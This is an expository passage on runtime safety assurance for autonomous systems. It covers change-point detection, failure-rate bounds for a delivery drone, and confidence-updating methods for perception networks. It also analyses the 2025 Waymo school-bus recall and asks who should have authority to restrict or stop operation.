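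The makers should compare new data with a fixed record from before release. If they compared each month with the previous one, they would soon stop seeing a permanent rise, because both months would include it. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes this problem in detectors that keep no earlier evidence.

A CUSUM can also work within a single journey. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies one to a driverless car's predictions of how other road users will move. In one example, the CUSUM detected unfamiliar behaviour after 14 time steps. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a different threshold for each driving mode, which shortened the detection delay without increasing false alarms.

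### The drone's first unrecovered loss

Five months after release, the total reaches 150,000 flight hours. The drone has now lost its position six times, as expected from the earlier rate, but it failed to recover from the sixth loss. Just before that, the direct 95% upper bound on unrecovered losses was 20 per million hours. It is now

4.74 / 150,000 = 0.000032 per hour

or 32 per million. The failure does not show that the drone exceeds its limit of 10 per million, since a drone exactly at the limit would have a 78% chance of at least one unrecovered loss in this time. But the makers' claim rested on the product of two bounds, one on losses and one on failed recoveries, and the new product depends on how they count the failed recovery.

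| Evidence about recovery | Bound on losses, per million hours | Bound on failed recoveries | Product, per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 staged tests only | 87 | 6.0% | 5.2 |
| Tests and real losses together: one failure in 66 | 87 | 8.2% | 7.1 |
| Real losses only: one failure in six | 87 | 64% | 56 |

The first row is wrong because it ignores the failed recovery, so the bound improves from 6.1 to 5.2 just after the drone has failed. The second row would still meet the limit, but it is valid only if the staged tests represent real losses, and the makers have to re-examine that assumption. If staged and real recoveries were equally likely to fail, there would be only a 9% chance that the single failure would be among the six real ones. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, but six real losses are too few to show whether it holds.

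The engineers may be able to determine the cause of the loss from the flight log. If a blocked signal caused it, as in many of the tests, they can reasonably combine the two sets of evidence, provided that nothing else about the event was unusual. If a power fault disabled both devices, the 60 tests are irrelevant to that kind of loss. The best evidence is then one such failure in 150,000 hours, which gives a bound of 32 per million hours, so the claim is no longer supported.

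In that case, the makers have to separate the power supplies and stage the power fault repeatedly on the repaired drone. They need evidence that the repair works and has not introduced another fault.

### Updating confidence during operation

Some researchers want to update an assurance case automatically from moment to moment. The underwater robot that replans its mission already updates its own failure rates this way. Herd and Heinemann apply subjective logic to the claim that a car's neural network detects traffic cones. They examine ten camera frames at a time and count a frame as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 that the indicator is satisfied, with an uncertainty of 0.17. Their method adds this evidence to the original opinion about the claim. If there are violations, it also immediately moves some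 of the belief in the claim to disbelief, a larger penalty than ordinary Bayesian updating would give.

In tests of the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, belief in the claim fell quickly when some cones hid others and the network missed several. It then recovered slowly. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty because it provided fewer observations.

The simulator provided the position of every cone, but a real car would need another sensor or a later check by people to identify the cones it had missed. The threshold is also too lenient for the claim. The network found 96% of cones before release, but if it began to miss 40% in every frame, there would be no violations and confidence in the claim would rise. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although they may show the same cones.

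*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. If the car assigns a probability of 80% to one situation and 20% to another, it divides each new success or failure between them in that proportion. An overall estimate combines the separate ones, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

In a synthetic test with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, the method recovered the preset failure rates after 5,000 simulated cycles. Herd and colleagues then applied it to a neural network that detects people in photographs of American roads.

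| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog. Herd and colleagues treat that result mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict use in fog. The exact 95% interval for five out of 22 is about 8% to 45%, which is already good evidence that the network does worse in fog, unless most of the 22 people were in just a few images.

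The method is better at finding situations where a network performs poorly than at detecting sudden change, because it gives old observations the same weight as new ones. If a network had found 6,500 of 10,000 people and then found only half of the next 1,000, its estimated detection rate would fall only from 65% to 64%. The photograph test used a fixed set of images, so it did not examine changes over time. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three possible values each would give 59,049 situations.

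*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a Bayesian network for automated valet parking, built from a hazard analysis and fault trees. Its nodes include fog, lighting, speed, the coverage of the training data and the uncertainty of the object detector. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which engineers can refine from simulations. As the car drives, its sensors measure the current conditions, and the network uses them to calculate how much confidence to place in the detector.

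They demonstrated this in CARLA with a script that changed the weather during the drive. This showed that the calculation can run inside the control loop, but they did not report whether detection errors became more common when confidence fell. One rule that their software learned from simulations would permit operation in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres and forbid it when visibility is better. That seems backwards, and engineers should check such rules before a car relies on them.

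### Waymo and the school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because the vehicles could drive past stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an update that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on while children might be crossing.

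| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the update widely |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
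| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix was adequate |

*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure could be correct even if the claim that the cars stop for school buses was false. None of the cases in the recall led to a collision, so crash statistics would not have revealed them. A suitable indicator would be the fraction of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car passes the bus. Miles driven are a poor measure of exposure here because most involve no school bus.

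The same measure would allow a fair comparison with people. Austin's school district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News, and human drivers account for nearly all of them. But there are far more human drivers than Waymos, so the total does not show which is more likely to pass a given bus illegally.

Austin ISD counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. About three would be expected in those 15 days at the earlier rate, so five does not show that the problem had worsened, but it gives no sign of improvement either. Some of the cars may still have been waiting for the fix.

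Waymo later told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement". It would have needed about 20 school weeks without a pass in Austin to show with 95% confidence that the fix had cut passes there by 90%, assuming the number of cars and buses stayed the same.

The pass in January had a different cause from the one in the recall report. According to the preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. An indicator that counted every pass would have included this case, unlike one limited to the original software fault. The safety claim covers the whole service, so its indicators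 have to cover the remote staff too.

Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and counting citations is a weaker measure than counting violations, since the first known violation, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

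### Who may restrict or stop operation

Waymo took 38 days from the first known case to decide to release a fix, and another 18 days to finish installing it. The cars kept operating throughout. The school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

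Waymo had reason to keep operating because it believed the fix worked, and because replacing its trips with human-driven ones could cause more injuries if its cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. But the district had evidence that one claim was false, and Waymo's cars had not yet encountered enough school buses to show that the fix had made it true again. Temporarily restricting the cars near school bus routes would have addressed that claim while leaving most of the service running.

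The drone's makers should settle these questions before release. The drone has to decide whether to land, because no person can act within 30 seconds. The duty manager should be able to close a route or ground the fleet without approval from anyone responsible for delivery targets. For noisier indicators, Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists for a set period or number of observations. That is sensible for signal dropouts, but an unrecovered loss should ground the fleet at once.

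Restarting should require more authority than stopping. After the power fault, the duty manager grounds the fleet, and the engineers repair the drone and repeat the tests. The person who signed the original approval then decides whether the revised case supports the claim, and the regulator can keep the drones grounded if it disagrees. If only one depot has drones with the shared power supply, the other depots can resume first, once an inspection confirms that their drones are wired differently.
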